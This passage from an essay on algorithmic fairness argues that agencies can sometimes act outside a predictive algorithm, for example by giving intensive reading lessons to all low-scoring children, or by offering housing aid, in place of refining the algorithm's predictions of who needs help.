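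Hedden also favors remedies outside the algorithm, and draws an analogy to charging drivers for using crowded roads. If the charge burdens poor people, a city could lower their income taxes instead of complicating the charge. Similarly, an agency could keep an accurate predictor and address inequality by other means. Hedden concedes that this may be politically impossible and that developers often lack the power to do it.

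For reading problems, this approach could make the dispute much less important. In the earlier example, either all 425 low-scoring children had a disability, or 200 did and the rest lacked good teaching. If the district gave all 425 intensive reading lessons, it would reach every low-scoring child with a disability in either case, and it would also help any who only needed better teaching.

The lessons would cost more than serving 200 children, although the district could save some money on evaluations and software. Narayanan describes work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by helping more people than by improving its predictions of who needs help most. The district would still need to classify children, because some need specialized teaching that a general program does not provide, and classification gives them a legal right to services.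 A district could also use weak general lessons as an excuse to delay evaluations.

Urgent decisions about safety are harder to avoid. Housing aid might keep some families from being reported to the child abuse hotline, but screeners would still have to decide which of the remaining children were in danger. Narayanan also admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements to an algorithm delay deeper reform. An agency that must use a screening tool this year has reason to improve it while also working on the conditions that lead to reports.

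Better services can also produce evidence about the original dispute. If most of the district's low scorers caught up after a few months of good lessons, poor teaching would become a more likely explanation for their scores. If many still struggled, the district would have a stronger reason to evaluate those students for a disability.
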